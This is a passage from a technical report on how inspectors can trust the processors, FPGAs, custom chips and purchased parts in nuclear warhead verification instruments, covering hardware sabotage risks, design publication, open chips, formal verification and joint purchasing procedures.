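Kütt and Glaser also argue that a slow processor with little capacity leaves hardly any room for a software backdoor. This is true of elaborate backdoors, such as a program that recognizes a face or decodes a complicated radio signal. But a 6502 can easily run the few instructions that turn a fail into a pass, so the inspector still has to read the program, though it is short.

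The 6502 is still too complicated to test completely. The registers that a program can use hold 54 bits, which allows about 1.8 × 10^16 combinations. At a million combinations per second, testing them all would take about 570 years, even without counting the memory. The chip also has documented meanings for only 151 of its 256 possible instruction codes, and many of the others have effects that the designers never intended. Hobbyists have catalogued these effects, and an inspector can check that the program never uses those codes.

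A forger could make the 6502 much smaller than the original. Scaled down by a factor of 600, a complete 6502 would fit into a square about 7 micrometres across. A modern chip in a 6502 package could therefore run every 6502 program correctly and have nearly all its area free for other circuits. The simplicity of the published design helps the inspector only after they have established that the chip in the socket follows it.

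### What age protects against

The 6502's age is a reason to trust it, separate from its simplicity. Kütt and Glaser consider it implausible that anyone in the 1970s built in a flaw that has gone undetected since and could defeat an instrument whose hardware and software nobody had yet specified. A newly made copy of the 6502 would be just as simple but would lack the advantage of age, while an 80386 from 1986 would be old but much more complex.

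This argument is strong against sabotage by the designer or the original factory, but it depends on when the individual chip was made. In their 2017 talk, Kütt and Glaser showed five 6502s made between 1978 and 2012, including one from an Atari arcade machine. The two oldest, from 1978 and 1982, predate the first work on CIVET. The two newest, from 2000 and 2012, were made while several governments were developing information barriers, but before Kütt and Glaser proposed using this processor in one. A manufacturer making the chip after 2017 could have read the proposal.

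The Western Design Center still makes 6502-family processors and estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. Its current version is a redesign with a different transistor technology, so the circuit that the Visual 6502 team traced is not a reference for it. A buyer of new chips therefore loses the protection that an old chip's age provides and much of the benefit of the reverse engineering.

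Stocks of old processors will eventually run out. The neutron counters Sandia designed in the late 1980s stayed in use for about three decades, until engineers were phoning retired vendors for spare parts, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*. Sandia then redesigned the equipment with modern parts, and Russian specialists inspected it for 30 days. But Sandia built fewer than 24 sets, and a treaty that needed a similar number of instruments could set aside enough old processors at the start.

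The history of each chip is a greater problem. Sellers of vintage parts can rarely document where a processor has been for forty years, and a host who knows which model the inspectors want can prepare a forgery. Kütt and Glaser list four possible checks and hope that one will work: imaging the silicon, dating the chip or its package, proving where it came from, and testing its logic. A logic test alone would miss a dormant switch, and the package's date proves little if somebody has put new silicon inside.

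The rest of the computer needs the same attention. An Apple IIe contains two custom Apple chips, one of which controls access to the memory. A converter on an added card turns each detector pulse into a number before the 6502 receives it, so a rigged converter could falsify the spectrum even if nobody had tampered with the processor. The machine has 64 kilobytes of memory, and the IBX II program and its data need less than six, which leaves room to store dozens of spectra at 512 bytes each. Kütt and Glaser suggest a simpler alternative with only a 6502 or similar processor, some memory and a few other components. That would remove Apple's custom chips and the spare memory, but somebody would have to build the computer now, and only its old components would be protected by their age.

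### Single-board computers in safeguards

Engineers have chosen much more powerful processors for equipment used in nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check that civilian nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes a 2014 Sandia prototype, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which gives inspectors a copy of the data from a plant operator's own instruments. A small box in the cable reads the passing signals, adds a time stamp and a digital signature, encrypts the copy and sends it to the inspector's computer.

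An earlier version of EDAS used a PC/104 computer and Windows XP. The 2014 version uses a BeagleBone Black, a cheap single-board computer with a 1 GHz processor. It runs a Java program and an open-source cryptographic library on Ubuntu Linux. Replacements are easy to buy, the program can run on another board if this one goes out of production, and anyone can examine the source code of the main software. The processor can also sign and encrypt a continuous stream of data with standard methods, which would be extremely slow on a 1 MHz chip.

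The operator doesn't have to trust the Linux computer much, because the operator's own signal wires run straight through the box and an isolating circuit lets signals pass to the computer but not back. Even a malicious program should therefore be unable to alter the operator's readings.

The inspector is less well protected, because the same computer makes the copy and signs it. A valid signature shows which box sent the data, but the box could have changed them before signing. To rule this out, the inspector would have to check Linux, the Java software and a processor whose design is not public. The board also has Ethernet and power connectors that EDAS does not use, although Geelhood and colleagues advise leaving no spare inputs. The prototype had a plastic case, and its designers left a tamper-indicating enclosure for later.

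These weaknesses matter less in safeguards than in warhead inspection. Thomas and colleagues intended the copied data to supplement inspectors' independent measurements, so a false copy might conflict with other evidence. A warhead inspector may have only the instrument's pass or fail light. Developers have nevertheless used similar boards for warhead work. *An Information Barrier for Radiography Image Verification* describes open-source processor boards that compare X-ray images of an inspected item with a reference set, using separate hardware for the sensitive and non-sensitive steps. Comparing images takes far more computing than comparing IBX II's twelve numbers, and the inspector has to rely on the board for the result.

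## Deciding whether to use FPGAs or custom chips

Three of the eight information barriers that Kütt and Glaser compared contain an FPGA, and the American system of 2000 had one on its input/output card. One reason to use an FPGA is speed. Each second, a converter in IBX, the first Princeton instrument, measures the detector's voltage 125 million times and produces about 220 megabytes of data. The FPGA picks out the gamma-ray pulses, so the software only has to read about three microseconds of data for each one (Kütt, Göttsche and Glaser 2016, *Disarmament Hacking 2.0*).

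An FPGA also lets the parties load a processor whose complete design they have read. Without one, they must either use a circuit that a manufacturer already sells or order an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip made for one purpose that nobody can reconfigure.

### How an FPGA becomes a particular circuit

An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of logic blocks with wires between them. The blocks contain flip-flops and lookup tables. A lookup table with four inputs stores 16 bits, one output for each combination of inputs, so it can act as any of the 2^16 = 65,536 logic functions of four inputs. Switches where the wires meet determine which outputs reach which inputs. The GateMate, a German FPGA that Burtsev, Passaretti and colleagues (2026) tested in *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System*, has 20,480 blocks in a 160 by 128 grid.

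Engineers describe the circuit they want in a hardware description language. One program translates this description into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. A second program places each element on the grid and finds a route for each connection. A third writes the result as a configuration file, whose bits fill in the lookup tables and set the switches. As Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of hardware reverse engineering, the configuration memory typically loses its contents without power. The FPGA then has to reload the file at every start, usually from a separate memory chip.

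The design steps for an ASIC are much the same until the end, when the design becomes a set of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to form the circuit in silicon (Somlo, 2019, *Field Stripping a Weapons System*). A microcontroller also has a fixed circuit, which carries out the instructions in its program one after another. An FPGA's configuration determines the circuit itself, and all parts of that circuit can work at once. If the parties load a processor into an FPGA, the inspector has to check both the configuration and the processor's program.

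### Hiding the circuit from the chip's maker

Somebody who sabotages a microcontroller at the factory knows which transistors compare two numbers. Trimberger (2007), in *Trusted Design in FPGAs*, argues that a saboteur at an FPGA factory doesn't know this, because the customer adds the circuit later. The saboteur also doesn't know which chips will go into a sensitive device, and so has to alter all of them. Most go to commercial customers, any of whom might return a faulty chip and expose the change. Trimberger worked for Xilinx, which makes FPGAs, but the argument is sound, though limited. Using an FPGA hides the circuit from the saboteur, much as buying anonymously hides the buyer.

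If a saboteur rigs one of the GateMate's 20,480 blocks, and the pass/fail result is equally likely to end up in any of them, the chance that it lands in the rigged block is about 0.005%. Rigging 205 blocks raises the chance to 1%. Trimberger suggests building critical parts of the circuit three times, in different places, and taking a majority vote, so that the saboteur has to corrupt two of the three copies in the same way. If each copy independently has a probability *f* of landing on a rigged block, the probability that at least two do is 3*f*² − 2*f*³, or about 0.03% when *f* is 1%.

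This protection weakens once the parties publish the design, because anybody who makes or swaps a chip after that can look up which block holds the result. In bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, the designer of a secure messaging device proposes varying the layout with a random seed, a number that changes where the placement program puts each element. The parties to a treaty could draw the seed together after the chips arrive. If both then ran the same tools with it, they should get the same configuration file. They would still have a golden copy, and nobody could have prepared a chip for that layout.

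A random seed does not move the chip's pins, however. The published board design shows which pin drives the pass light, so an attacker could rig that pin's output circuit to turn on the light without knowing the layout. In *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer*, Somlo (2019) argues that sabotage during manufacture can at worst make an FPGA computer stop working. That is too optimistic for an instrument whose entire output travels over a few wires. Trimberger recognizes the circuits that protect the configuration as another fixed target, but points out that they are a very small part of the chip. One thorough examination of them would also cover every design that uses the same chip model.

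### Loading an open processor

In 2001, White proposed an open processor for arms control instruments, giving as an example LEON, a design for the European Space Agency that runs programs written for Sun's SPARC processors. White reported that LEON's source code, a compiler and other tools for writing its software were available under an open licence. As an ASIC, LEON takes up about 35,000 gates and can run at 125 MHz. In an FPGA of the time it reached 45 MHz, still 45 times the clock rate of the 6502 in IBX II.

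LEON is much more complicated than a 6502. At four transistors per gate, a common rule of thumb, it would have about 140,000 transistors, 33 times as many. Some of these are for a memory controller, timers and serial ports, which would otherwise need separate chips. White thought a simple board could consist of the FPGA, two memory chips, a couple of serial-port drivers and some simple logic chips.

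Somlo later loaded a 64-bit processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, into a Lattice FPGA. Open tools produce the configuration file, and the finished computer can run these tools to rebuild its own file, though slowly. This reduces the need to trust another computer to build it. According to *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down* (Somlo, 2023), the computer runs at 50 MHz, has 512 megabytes of memory, and is the slowest computer still able to start Fedora 37, a version of Linux. The single-board computer in Sandia's EDAS prototype has a clock rate 20 times as high. An inspector would also have to account for Linux, so a machine like this makes sense only when the measurement requires it.

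Some instruments may not need a processor. Kütt and colleagues suggested that the FPGA in IBX could perhaps do everything, which would remove the complex processor beside it. IBX compares two gamma-ray spectra by finding the largest difference between their running totals and checking it against a threshold, which a fixed circuit could do. The inspector would then read a hardware description instead of a program, an operating system and a processor manual.

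### What stays closed

An inspector can read the design of an open processor in an FPGA, but not the manufacturer's silicon that it runs on. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* treats the silicon and the user's circuit as separate problems, and considers the silicon as hard to check as an ASIC. An FPGA also has more silicon to check. According to the security firm IOActive (2024), it uses many more transistors than an ASIC for the same design, which increases power consumption and the cost of each device.

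The manufacturer's manuals do not cover everything in an FPGA. French, Schmidt and Dasu (2017), in *Initial approaches for discovery of undocumented functionality in FPGAs*, examined one type of arithmetic block in a Xilinx Virtex-5 and identified what 1,136 undocumented modes did. An inspector who has to rule out additional functions can't ignore such modes, even though they need not be malicious.

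The configuration file is also often hard to read. Manufacturers typically do not disclose which bits control which parts of the chip, and Karadağ and colleagues found that even the best open documentation projects were incomplete. Sometimes a file doesn't show whether a component is unused or working in its default state. An inspector who cannot read the file has to trust the program that wrote it. Trimberger proposes comparing the finished design with the original, using software that finds added logic and connections. But if the manufacturer's software also supplies the description of the finished design, it could leave out anything that was added.

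Brotz breaks the problem into a chain of comparisons. The inspector checks the hardware description against the agreed requirements, the netlist against the description, and the configuration file against the netlist. Each comparison is functional, because the two items have different forms but should do the same thing. Some doubt remains even when they appear to match. Once the parties accept a configuration file, later checks can be exact, bit by bit. In 2019 many tools for functional comparison did not exist. Brotz suggested testing new ones on designs with deliberate changes, to measure how many of the changes they detect.

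Researchers have also repeatedly found weaknesses in the features that commercial FPGAs use to protect their configuration files.

### One-time programming and readout

An FPGA that loads its configuration at every start can hold the intended circuit during the examination and a different one during the measurement. Geelhood and colleagues therefore preferred a type that can be configured only once. They wanted the inspector to be able to read the configuration from the chip and compare it with a golden copy, and the board to prevent anyone from writing to the chip again.

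Trimberger writes that all programmable logic devices have privacy settings to prevent readout, and that Xilinx's Virtex chips disable readout after they load an encrypted file. These features stop competitors from copying a design. The parties to a treaty don't need that protection for a design they have already published, so they can leave encryption off and readout on.

A more serious difficulty is that the inspector must rely on the suspect chip to report its own configuration. A rigged FPGA could return the golden copy while it runs another circuit. The bunniestudios essay notes that malicious hardware can similarly forge a hash, a short fingerprint used to detect changes in a file. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Field programmable gate array bitstream verification* describes a check that doesn't require reading out the configuration. The approved configuration includes a small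 circuit that produces a sequence from a shared key, and a separate device produces the same sequence for comparison. But the inspector still depends on what the FPGA sends out.

The inspector can read a reloadable FPGA's configuration file with trusted equipment, because the file is in a separate memory chip. Geelhood and colleagues describe a procedure for the instrument's program memory in which the parties choose one memory chip at random for the instrument, and the inspector takes another away to compare with the golden copy. The same procedure would suit the configuration file, and if the chips were write-once, nobody could rewrite the file later. Somebody could still replace the whole memory chip, so the inspector would need seals or a fresh check before each use. A one-time FPGA is harder to change after the examination, but also harder to examine independently.

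Trimberger mentions another option: loading the FPGA once in a secure place and never switching it off. This would suit few hosts, because they want an instrument to lose its secrets when it loses power.

Geelhood and colleagues also preferred an FPGA to a custom ASIC. A host could order two ASICs that look identical but work differently, let the inspector examine one and install the other. The team didn't see how an inspector could read out a function that the factory built in with a mask. They required the schematics, layout, masks and production records for any custom ASIC, but an inspector cannot tell from these which chip is in the socket.

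Two FPGAs, like two ASICs, can look identical but contain different silicon, though a rigged FPGA is harder to obtain. A host can get a second version of an ASIC by sending the factory another design, while a rigged FPGA requires somebody to alter or imitate a complicated commercial product. The inspector can also buy the same FPGA from another seller for comparison, which is impossible with a chip made for one project.

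One-time programming makes corrections and new uses expensive, because each change requires a new chip. A later Sandia project, described in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023), instead set out to build an instrument that its users can reprogram. Such an instrument could serve several kinds of inspection, but the inspector would have to repeat the examination after every change.

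### Open tools and open chip manufacture

Open tools have made it easier to check how a configuration file was produced. Cologne Chip, which makes the GateMate, recommends them for that chip. Burtsev and colleagues write that anyone can audit and reproduce every step from the hardware description to the configuration file, without a licence from the manufacturer. They used the chip for a safety controller that they plan to integrate into an MRI scanner.

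Part of their design came from an earlier project on an AMD FPGA. To move it, they had to replace AMD's proprietary buffers with their own code. The open tools and AMD's tools also interpreted some of the same code differently, so they simulated the design again to check its behaviour. A golden copy of a configuration file therefore has to come with the exact version and settings of every tool. The finished controller used 37.6% of the chip's lookup tables, and a hidden circuit could use the rest. A bit-by-bit comparison of the file would reveal a circuit added in the configuration, but not one built into the silicon.

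*An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (Maló, 2026) presents open tools for two older FPGA families. The only official software for them, ISE, has not changed since 2013. For the Spartan-3E, Maló ran ISE about 7,000 times on test designs and compared the output to find which bits control which features. Given the same finished layout, the open tool and ISE produced byte-for-byte identical configuration files for every design checked. If a design needs a feature whose bits nobody has measured, the open tool stops with an error instead of writing a file with unknown effects.

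The identical files are good evidence that ISE adds nothing unusual to a particular design in the last step. They are weaker evidence that ISE adds nothing to every design, because the open tool's format is based on ISE's output and could have copied such an addition as a normal part of the file. They also cannot show that the layout does what the hardware description specifies. To check that, Maló simulates the finished layout and compares it with the netlist.

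Claude Code, an AI programming tool, generated the code under Maló's direction. If this kind of work becomes cheap enough, each party could write its own tools and compare the resulting files instead of trusting a shared set.

The GateMate board in Burtsev and colleagues' test and the chips in Maló's project all load their configuration from outside the FPGA. The inspector can use open tools to determine what the configuration file should contain, but someone still has to confirm that the instrument loads that file.

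For ASICs, the equivalent step is an open process design kit, a public set of rules and building blocks for designing chips for a particular production line. Karadağ and colleagues recommend making open designs with such kits, because researchers could then legally publish microscope images of the chips together with the correct layout. This would give inspectors a complete reference. But the bunniestudios essay points out that even a full set of masks is of little use unless there is a practical way to match it to the chip in hand without destroying the chip. Inspectors can take apart other chips from the same batch, but the one in the instrument has to stay intact.

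### Which chip to choose

*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) compares custom chips (ASICs), FPGAs and general-purpose processors on cost and unneeded functionality. An ASIC can leave out everything the measurement does not use, but a small production run is expensive and the inspector has trouble confirming what is in the chip. If an old 8-bit processor can handle the measurement, it is still the easiest option to examine. An FPGA is better when the measurement needs more speed or the parties want to read the processor's design. Preferably, the FPGA is programmed with open tools and its configuration file is stored in write-once memory.

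| Choice | What the inspector can check | What the inspector must trust | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple commercial processor | The program, and another chip of the same model from an independent seller | The manufacturer's fixed circuit | It is fast enough for the measurement |
| Reloadable FPGA with closed tools | The configuration file in its separate memory chip | The silicon, the tools, and that nobody replaces the memory chip after the check | No suitable FPGA has open tools |
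| Reloadable FPGA with open tools | Every step from the hardware description to the file, and the file itself | The silicon, and that nobody replaces the memory chip after the check | The measurement needs speed or an open processor |
| One-time FPGA with readout | The configuration that the chip reports, before each use | The silicon, including the readout circuit, and any closed tools | The design is final and the host keeps the instrument between inspections |
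| ASIC made for the project | The design documents, and sample chips that a laboratory can take apart | That the installed chip matches the samples | No FPGA meets the speed or power limits, and there are enough chips for random selection |

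## Publishing the design

An inspector can rebuild the instrument's program, circuit boards and FPGA configuration file only from a disclosed design, so the parties have to decide what to disclose and who may read it.

### What a complete publication contains

The fullest list comes from White's "perfect" system. Both countries receive everything in source form, the form in which engineers write and edit a design:

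- the startup program, the operating system, and the code that collects and analyses the data
- the schematics of the circuit boards
- the schematics and gate layouts of the chips
- the compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, and the other tools that produced the software and the chips

White thought the meaning of "source form" was clear for software but less clear for hardware, and asked for each hardware design in two versions, a high-level definition of what the circuit does and a list of its logic gates. Board layouts should be published too, because an inspector working from photographs needs to know where every part and conductor should be.

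White thought all this was probably unattainable, partly because nobody makes every component from scratch. For example, neither party is likely to design its own line driver, the small chip that sends signals down a serial cable. White expected both to accept a mass-produced one and test whether it works.

Many chip designers cannot publish their layouts. *ZTEE*, an essay from the cryptocurrency research group Flashbots, explains that chip factories usually keep their process design kits confidential, and that their nondisclosure agreements also cover any layout made with a kit. Designers also license some blocks, such as memory controllers, from firms that keep the designs secret.

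The most advanced process with an open kit was a 130-nanometre one. Flashbots estimates that the same chip can cost 20 times as much to make at 130 nanometres as at 28, with power and speed five to ten times worse. The loss of speed would hardly matter in an instrument that needs only a 1 MHz processor, so its designers could in principle publish a custom chip down to the layout.

### Source code that rebuilds into the installed program

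A host could provide a convincing description of one program and install another. Even an accurate description could leave out a hundred bytes of the program. Source code is better evidence because the inspector can compile it with the published tools and compare the result, byte for byte, with the contents of the instrument's memory chip. If the two match, the source code and the tools account for every byte.

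This works only if the same source code always produces the same bytes. Many compilers insert the date or the name of a folder, so the parties also have to keep these details the same.

A match does not rule out a rigged compiler, which could add the same hidden switch to both the inspector's copy and the host's. This remains possible with ROM-DOS, because rebuilding it requires five closed tools. White's preferred system, eCos, uses the open-source GNU C compiler on Linux. Developers also build Linux with GNU C, so the parties can examine all the tools. But even an open compiler has to be built with an earlier one, and if that one is rigged, it could pass the rigging on to the new compiler. This is much less likely if each party starts from a different compiler and they get the same program.

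### Why a published design is not a trusted device

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, the hardware designer who writes the blog bunniestudios, helped build an open-source laptop called Novena. Journalists wanted to present it as a more trustworthy computer, but the team found that no modern computer would start without running closed programs before the user's own code. Huang concluded that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", meaning that neither gives a user any inherent reason for trust.

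The argument depends on a difference between files and objects. The Linux kernel has more than 25 million lines of code, and no user reads them all. Users can rely on experts who have reviewed the code, because they can use a hash to check that their own copy is identical to the reviewed one. A computer can check the hash just before it runs the program, which leaves almost no time for anyone to change the program after the check.

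Nobody can calculate a hash of a chip, and a thorough examination usually destroys it, so the user has to rely on a different chip from the one examined. Security engineers call the time between examining a device and using it the gap between time of check and time of use. Couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers may all handle the hardware during this gap. Huang adds that an attacker can buy a product, tamper with it and return it in its original box, and the shop may sell it to the intended victim. The gap is much longer for a treaty instrument that spends weeks in the host's building than for a program whose hash the computer has just checked.

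Publishing a design gives the inspector something to compare the device with, though Huang is right that publication by itself is not evidence about the device in the room. Flashbots points out that comparing chips with one another will expose one that differs from the rest, but will miss a trojan that the factory put into all of them. To find such a trojan, the inspector needs a reference they can trace back to a design people have read.

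Huang's later work shows how such a reference helps. The published source code of the Baochip-1x, a microcontroller Huang helped design, lists the chip's memory blocks and their sizes, and an infrared image shows the blocks on the actual chip. According to bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026), a hidden block of several kilobytes would be visible as an extra block. Without the source code, the inspector could count the blocks but would not know how many there should be. The method could still miss a few dozen bytes added to an existing block, which is too little to hold a substitute gamma-ray spectrum but may be enough for the instructions that turn a fail into a pass.

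A design can also make the comparison easier. For a secure messaging device, Huang chose a keyboard the owner can hold up to the light and a black-and-white screen whose transistors are all visible under a USB microscope. The owner checks the device and then seals it, so it does not need another full examination each time it has been out of sight.

### A partly open chip

The Baochip-1x went on pre-sale in March 2026. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes it in a 22-nanometre process, and its main processor runs at 350 MHz. CrossBar designed most of the chip for its own security products, and Huang added five open-source processor cores in unused space. bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x* and Baochip's *Chip Source Code* and sales page describe how much of the design is public.

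| Part of the design | Status |
|---|---|
| Startup program and operating system | Published; anyone can rebuild the exact startup program |
| Source code of the circuits that compute | Published |
| Main data bus, USB, clock generator, voltage regulators, analogue-to-digital converter, input/output pads, details of the self-test | Closed |
| Simulation | Open for a stand-in version of the chip; the full chip needs proprietary software |

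The physical layout is missing too, since no factory offers an open kit for a process this fine. CrossBar opened the source code "to the extent allowable by third-party constraints". Huang estimates that open chip manufacturing could take more than a decade to produce competitive products, and preferred to release a partly open chip now.

Huang defends the closed parts by comparing them to wires, because data should pass through them unchanged. Users can test this from outside, although Huang accepts that such tests cannot rule out a back door. This defence is weak for a warhead instrument, because a bus that changes one number on its way to the processor could turn a fail into a pass, and an output pad could drive the pass light directly. Testing these parts from outside can miss a hidden switch, just as testing the whole instrument can.

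The Baochip-1x also contains an ARM processor that its buyers cannot use. CrossBar's own version of the chip has the same processor, but the factory disables it on the Baochip-1x. Engineers who wanted an instrument with no unneeded functions would have to account for this complete second processor. They would also need to know which of two revisions they had, because CrossBar corrected the design after the first.

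### Disclosure to two governments or to everyone

White's list calls for disclosure to both countries, which reaches fewer people than publication but can cover more of the instrument. For example, a company that will not publish its source code may still sell copies of it, as the makers of ROM-DOS did.

Under bilateral disclosure, everyone who reads the design works for one of the two sides and may have a reason to hide a flaw. If the inspector's experts find that the instrument leaks secret data, their government may prefer to say nothing and collect the data. The host has a similar reason to keep quiet about a flaw that would let it falsify a result. Outside reviewers have less to gain from hiding flaws. Publication also lets other states judge the instrument for themselves, and Britain and Norway published the schematics of theirs.

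A commenter on Huang's blog noticed a possible weakness in the published design of the Baochip-1x. The chip's circuit for AES, a standard encryption method, used an old form of masking. Masking mixes secret values with random numbers so that the chip's power consumption does not reveal them. Researchers had shown in 2005 that this form can still leak secrets because signals inside the circuit briefly take other values before they settle. Huang replied that CrossBar had supplied the circuit and that Huang had not reviewed it.

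CrossBar's chief executive, Davis (2026), answered similar criticism in April in *Response to Recent Commentary on the CrossBar SPU*. Davis wrote that no current application used the circuit and that nobody had demonstrated an attack, but agreed that stronger masking would be better. In a warhead instrument, a leak of this kind would harm the host. The criticism also came after the factory had made chips, when nobody could correct the circuit in them, so parties to a treaty would do better to publish well before they build.

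The parties can't assume that anyone will read what they publish. Davis concedes that community examination works only if people examine the design. A $9.50 circuit board attracts hobbyists, but an instrument that exists in two dozen copies may not. The parties could pay universities to review the design or offer a reward for each flaw found. Flashbots suggests raising the rewards slowly, which would also indicate how much an attack costs.

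Publishing the design also helps attackers. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating secure products, a chip can score worse if public source code makes a flaw easier to find and exploit. This makes sense for a bank card, whose attacker is a stranger. In an arms inspection, the most likely attackers are the two parties, who already have the design, so keeping it secret would mainly exclude people who might help.

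Sellers and couriers could still use a published parts list to learn which components to rig. To prevent this, the parties can buy the parts before publishing the design and assemble the instrument after the reviews. If they need a different part because of a review, however, they have to buy it after its purpose has become public.

A host may also fear that the design itself gives away secrets. In a template instrument the secret is the reference measurement, which need not appear in the design. An attribute instrument contains thresholds, but a threshold well below the real value reveals little. A host that worries about undiscovered leaks is harder to reassure, because a new instrument has not had years of expert scrutiny. Huang notes that cryptographers trust AES because hundreds of experts from around the world have tried to break it for about 26 years.

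Flashbots proposes a compromise for chips whose layouts must stay confidential. The factory shows the layout to selected verifiers, who state publicly that the layout follows from the published netlist and matches an image of a real chip. One honest verifier could expose a false claim. Flashbots admits that people would trust the verifiers less if the factory chose them, but under a treaty each government could appoint its own. The factory might still refuse, because a verified image of the chip would reveal much of what the confidentiality agreements protect.

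### What AI-assisted proofs can check

AI has made published code much easier to check. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, with a computer checking each step of the proof. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most projects. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem, and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

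A proof can cover every input within stated limits, including the one value that triggers a hidden switch, whereas a test tries only some inputs. But the proof has to be about the right property. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs show that the tested programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check for inputs under 64 megabytes. A program can meet all those conditions and still turn a fail into a pass.

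To exclude such a switch, the parties would have to specify the correct answer, for example that the pass light comes on only when two spectra differ by less than an agreed amount. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. An information barrier is a favourable case because it does one short calculation and outputs only a few bits.

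AI can also review code without a complete specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tests four ways to find logic bugs, which break a program's unwritten rules but rarely cause failures that automated tools detect. The simplest methods worked best. A review like this might find a hidden switch, but a clean result would not rule one out.

Proofs about compiled code also reduce the need to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program as the processor would run it, so the proof doesn't assume that the compiler is free of bugs. An inspector could apply the same approach to the bytes read from an instrument's memory chip.

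All these proofs rely on a mathematical model of the processor. Anthropic and Theorem used a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and their results hold for a real chip only if it behaves like the model. If somebody has altered the comparison instruction in the delivered processor, the instrument can accept a fake even though the proof about the program is correct.

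## Buying the parts

If the parties to the treaty buy a part anonymously, a saboteur at the factory or in a warehouse must either alter a few units and hope that the parties buy one of them, or alter every unit and hope that no other customer notices.

### The odds for a saboteur who has to guess

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100,000 units of a chip each year and one of them goes into the instrument. To have a 50% chance of altering that one, the saboteur has to alter 50,000, nearly all of which go to other customers. If each altered chip has a one in 10,000 chance of being discovered, the saboteur can expect five discoveries, and the chance of none is e^−5, or about 0.7%. Altering only 1,000 chips lowers the risk of discovery to about 10%, but also lowers the chance of altering the one in the instrument to 1%.

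The weak point in this argument is the discovery rate. A switch that responds only to plutonium would stay off in a toy or a washing machine, so somebody would have to examine the chip itself to find it. If the chance of exposure is one in a million per chip, the saboteur can alter all 100,000 chips and have a 90% chance of escaping notice.

The method therefore works best with parts that other buyers inspect closely. On bunniestudios, Huang describes a tiny oscillator, the component that sets a circuit's timing. It suited mobile phones so well that Huang expected to compete with Apple and Samsung for it. Companies of that size can afford to take faulty chips apart.

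A specialized part reveals more to the seller about what the buyer is building. In IBX II, Kütt and Glaser used a ready-made high-voltage module to power the light sensor in their gamma-ray detector, mainly for safety. A seller of such modules could guess that the customer is building a detector. Kütt and Glaser write that ordinary discrete parts could easily replace the module, which would make the purchase less revealing.

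### Weaknesses in every unit

Buying anonymously does not protect against a weakness that the manufacturer has put, or left, in the whole product line. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey that concluded that no single way of verifying a chip gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The attacks they mention include malicious design blocks from outside suppliers and substituting different silicon inside the package. Anonymous buying makes it harder to target one customer with substituted silicon, but it does not help against a malicious design block, which is in every chip that uses the design.

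A chip that predates the project, such as an old 6502, is unlikely to contain a switch tailored to one warhead measurement. A general weakness, such as an undocumented way to change a processor's instructions, is more worrying, because a government that knows about it can wait until it hosts an inspection and then exploit it while the instrument is in its building.

The parties could avoid chips designed or made in either of their countries. They could also measure each item with two instruments whose processors come from unrelated designers, though they would then have to examine two designs.

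### When a chip's internal code can stay closed

Geelhood and colleagues had to decide what to do about chips whose makers would not reveal their internal code. Their example was the processor in a system called Ranger, which has a built-in interpreter for the programming language Forth. They had the Forth program that ran on it and the manufacturer's documentation, but not the interpreter's source code. They considered this acceptable under three conditions:

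- The interpreter is part of the chip's mask, so the factory fixes it in the silicon.
- The designer who buys the chip cannot readily alter the interpreter without destroying the chip.
- The chip has a mass market, so the inspector can compare it with one bought independently.

They were stricter about processors that keep their program in flash or other erasable memory. The instrument's designer can easily change such a program, so they wanted its source code.

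The first two conditions protect the inspector against the host that buys the chip. The third also protects against a manufacturer that makes a special version for the host, because that version would differ from the chip sold in shops. But the comparison has to include the silicon.

Comparison is easier with software. Geelhood and colleagues would accept a commercial compiler without its source code if both parties agreed on a way to show that nobody had corrupted it. They suggested buying it anonymously, then checking each copy's digital signature or comparing the copies byte for byte. Comparing the copies is the better test, because a signature shows only that the vendor released the copy, and a vendor under pressure could sign a special copy for one customer. An anonymous buyer would get the ordinary version, and the special copy would not match it. Geelhood and colleagues still preferred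 open-source tools.

A mass market also helps a cheater. Geelhood and colleagues put little value on seals that the host supplies, because a host planning a large diversion could easily get identical replacements. A host can likewise buy as many copies of a common chip as it likes, study them and prepare a forgery.

### A purchasing procedure

A party that buys the parts alone becomes their supplier under the rule of last sole control, so the other party has reason to distrust the parts. If each party buys some of the parts, an option Brotz mentions, each would still distrust the other's share. A joint team seems better for small parts. One buyer from each party goes to the shop, and they carry the parts away together, so neither party is ever alone with them.

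The American laboratories' rules on records, spares and random selection could fit into a procedure like this:

1. Before they publish the design, the parties work out how many units they need. Geelhood and colleagues want enough for the instruments, for spares, for inspection and for an archive.
2. Joint teams buy each part from several sellers, which they choose by lot shortly beforehand. No seller receives the whole parts list.
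3. The teams record the seller, date, lot number and production run of every component, and leave the manufacturer's markings on it.
4. The parties store the parts under both sides' seals, mix the units of each part, and decide by lot which unit goes on which board.
5. The host certifies all the finished boards. The inspector then draws one for use and several to take home, and the remaining boards go back into the sealed store.
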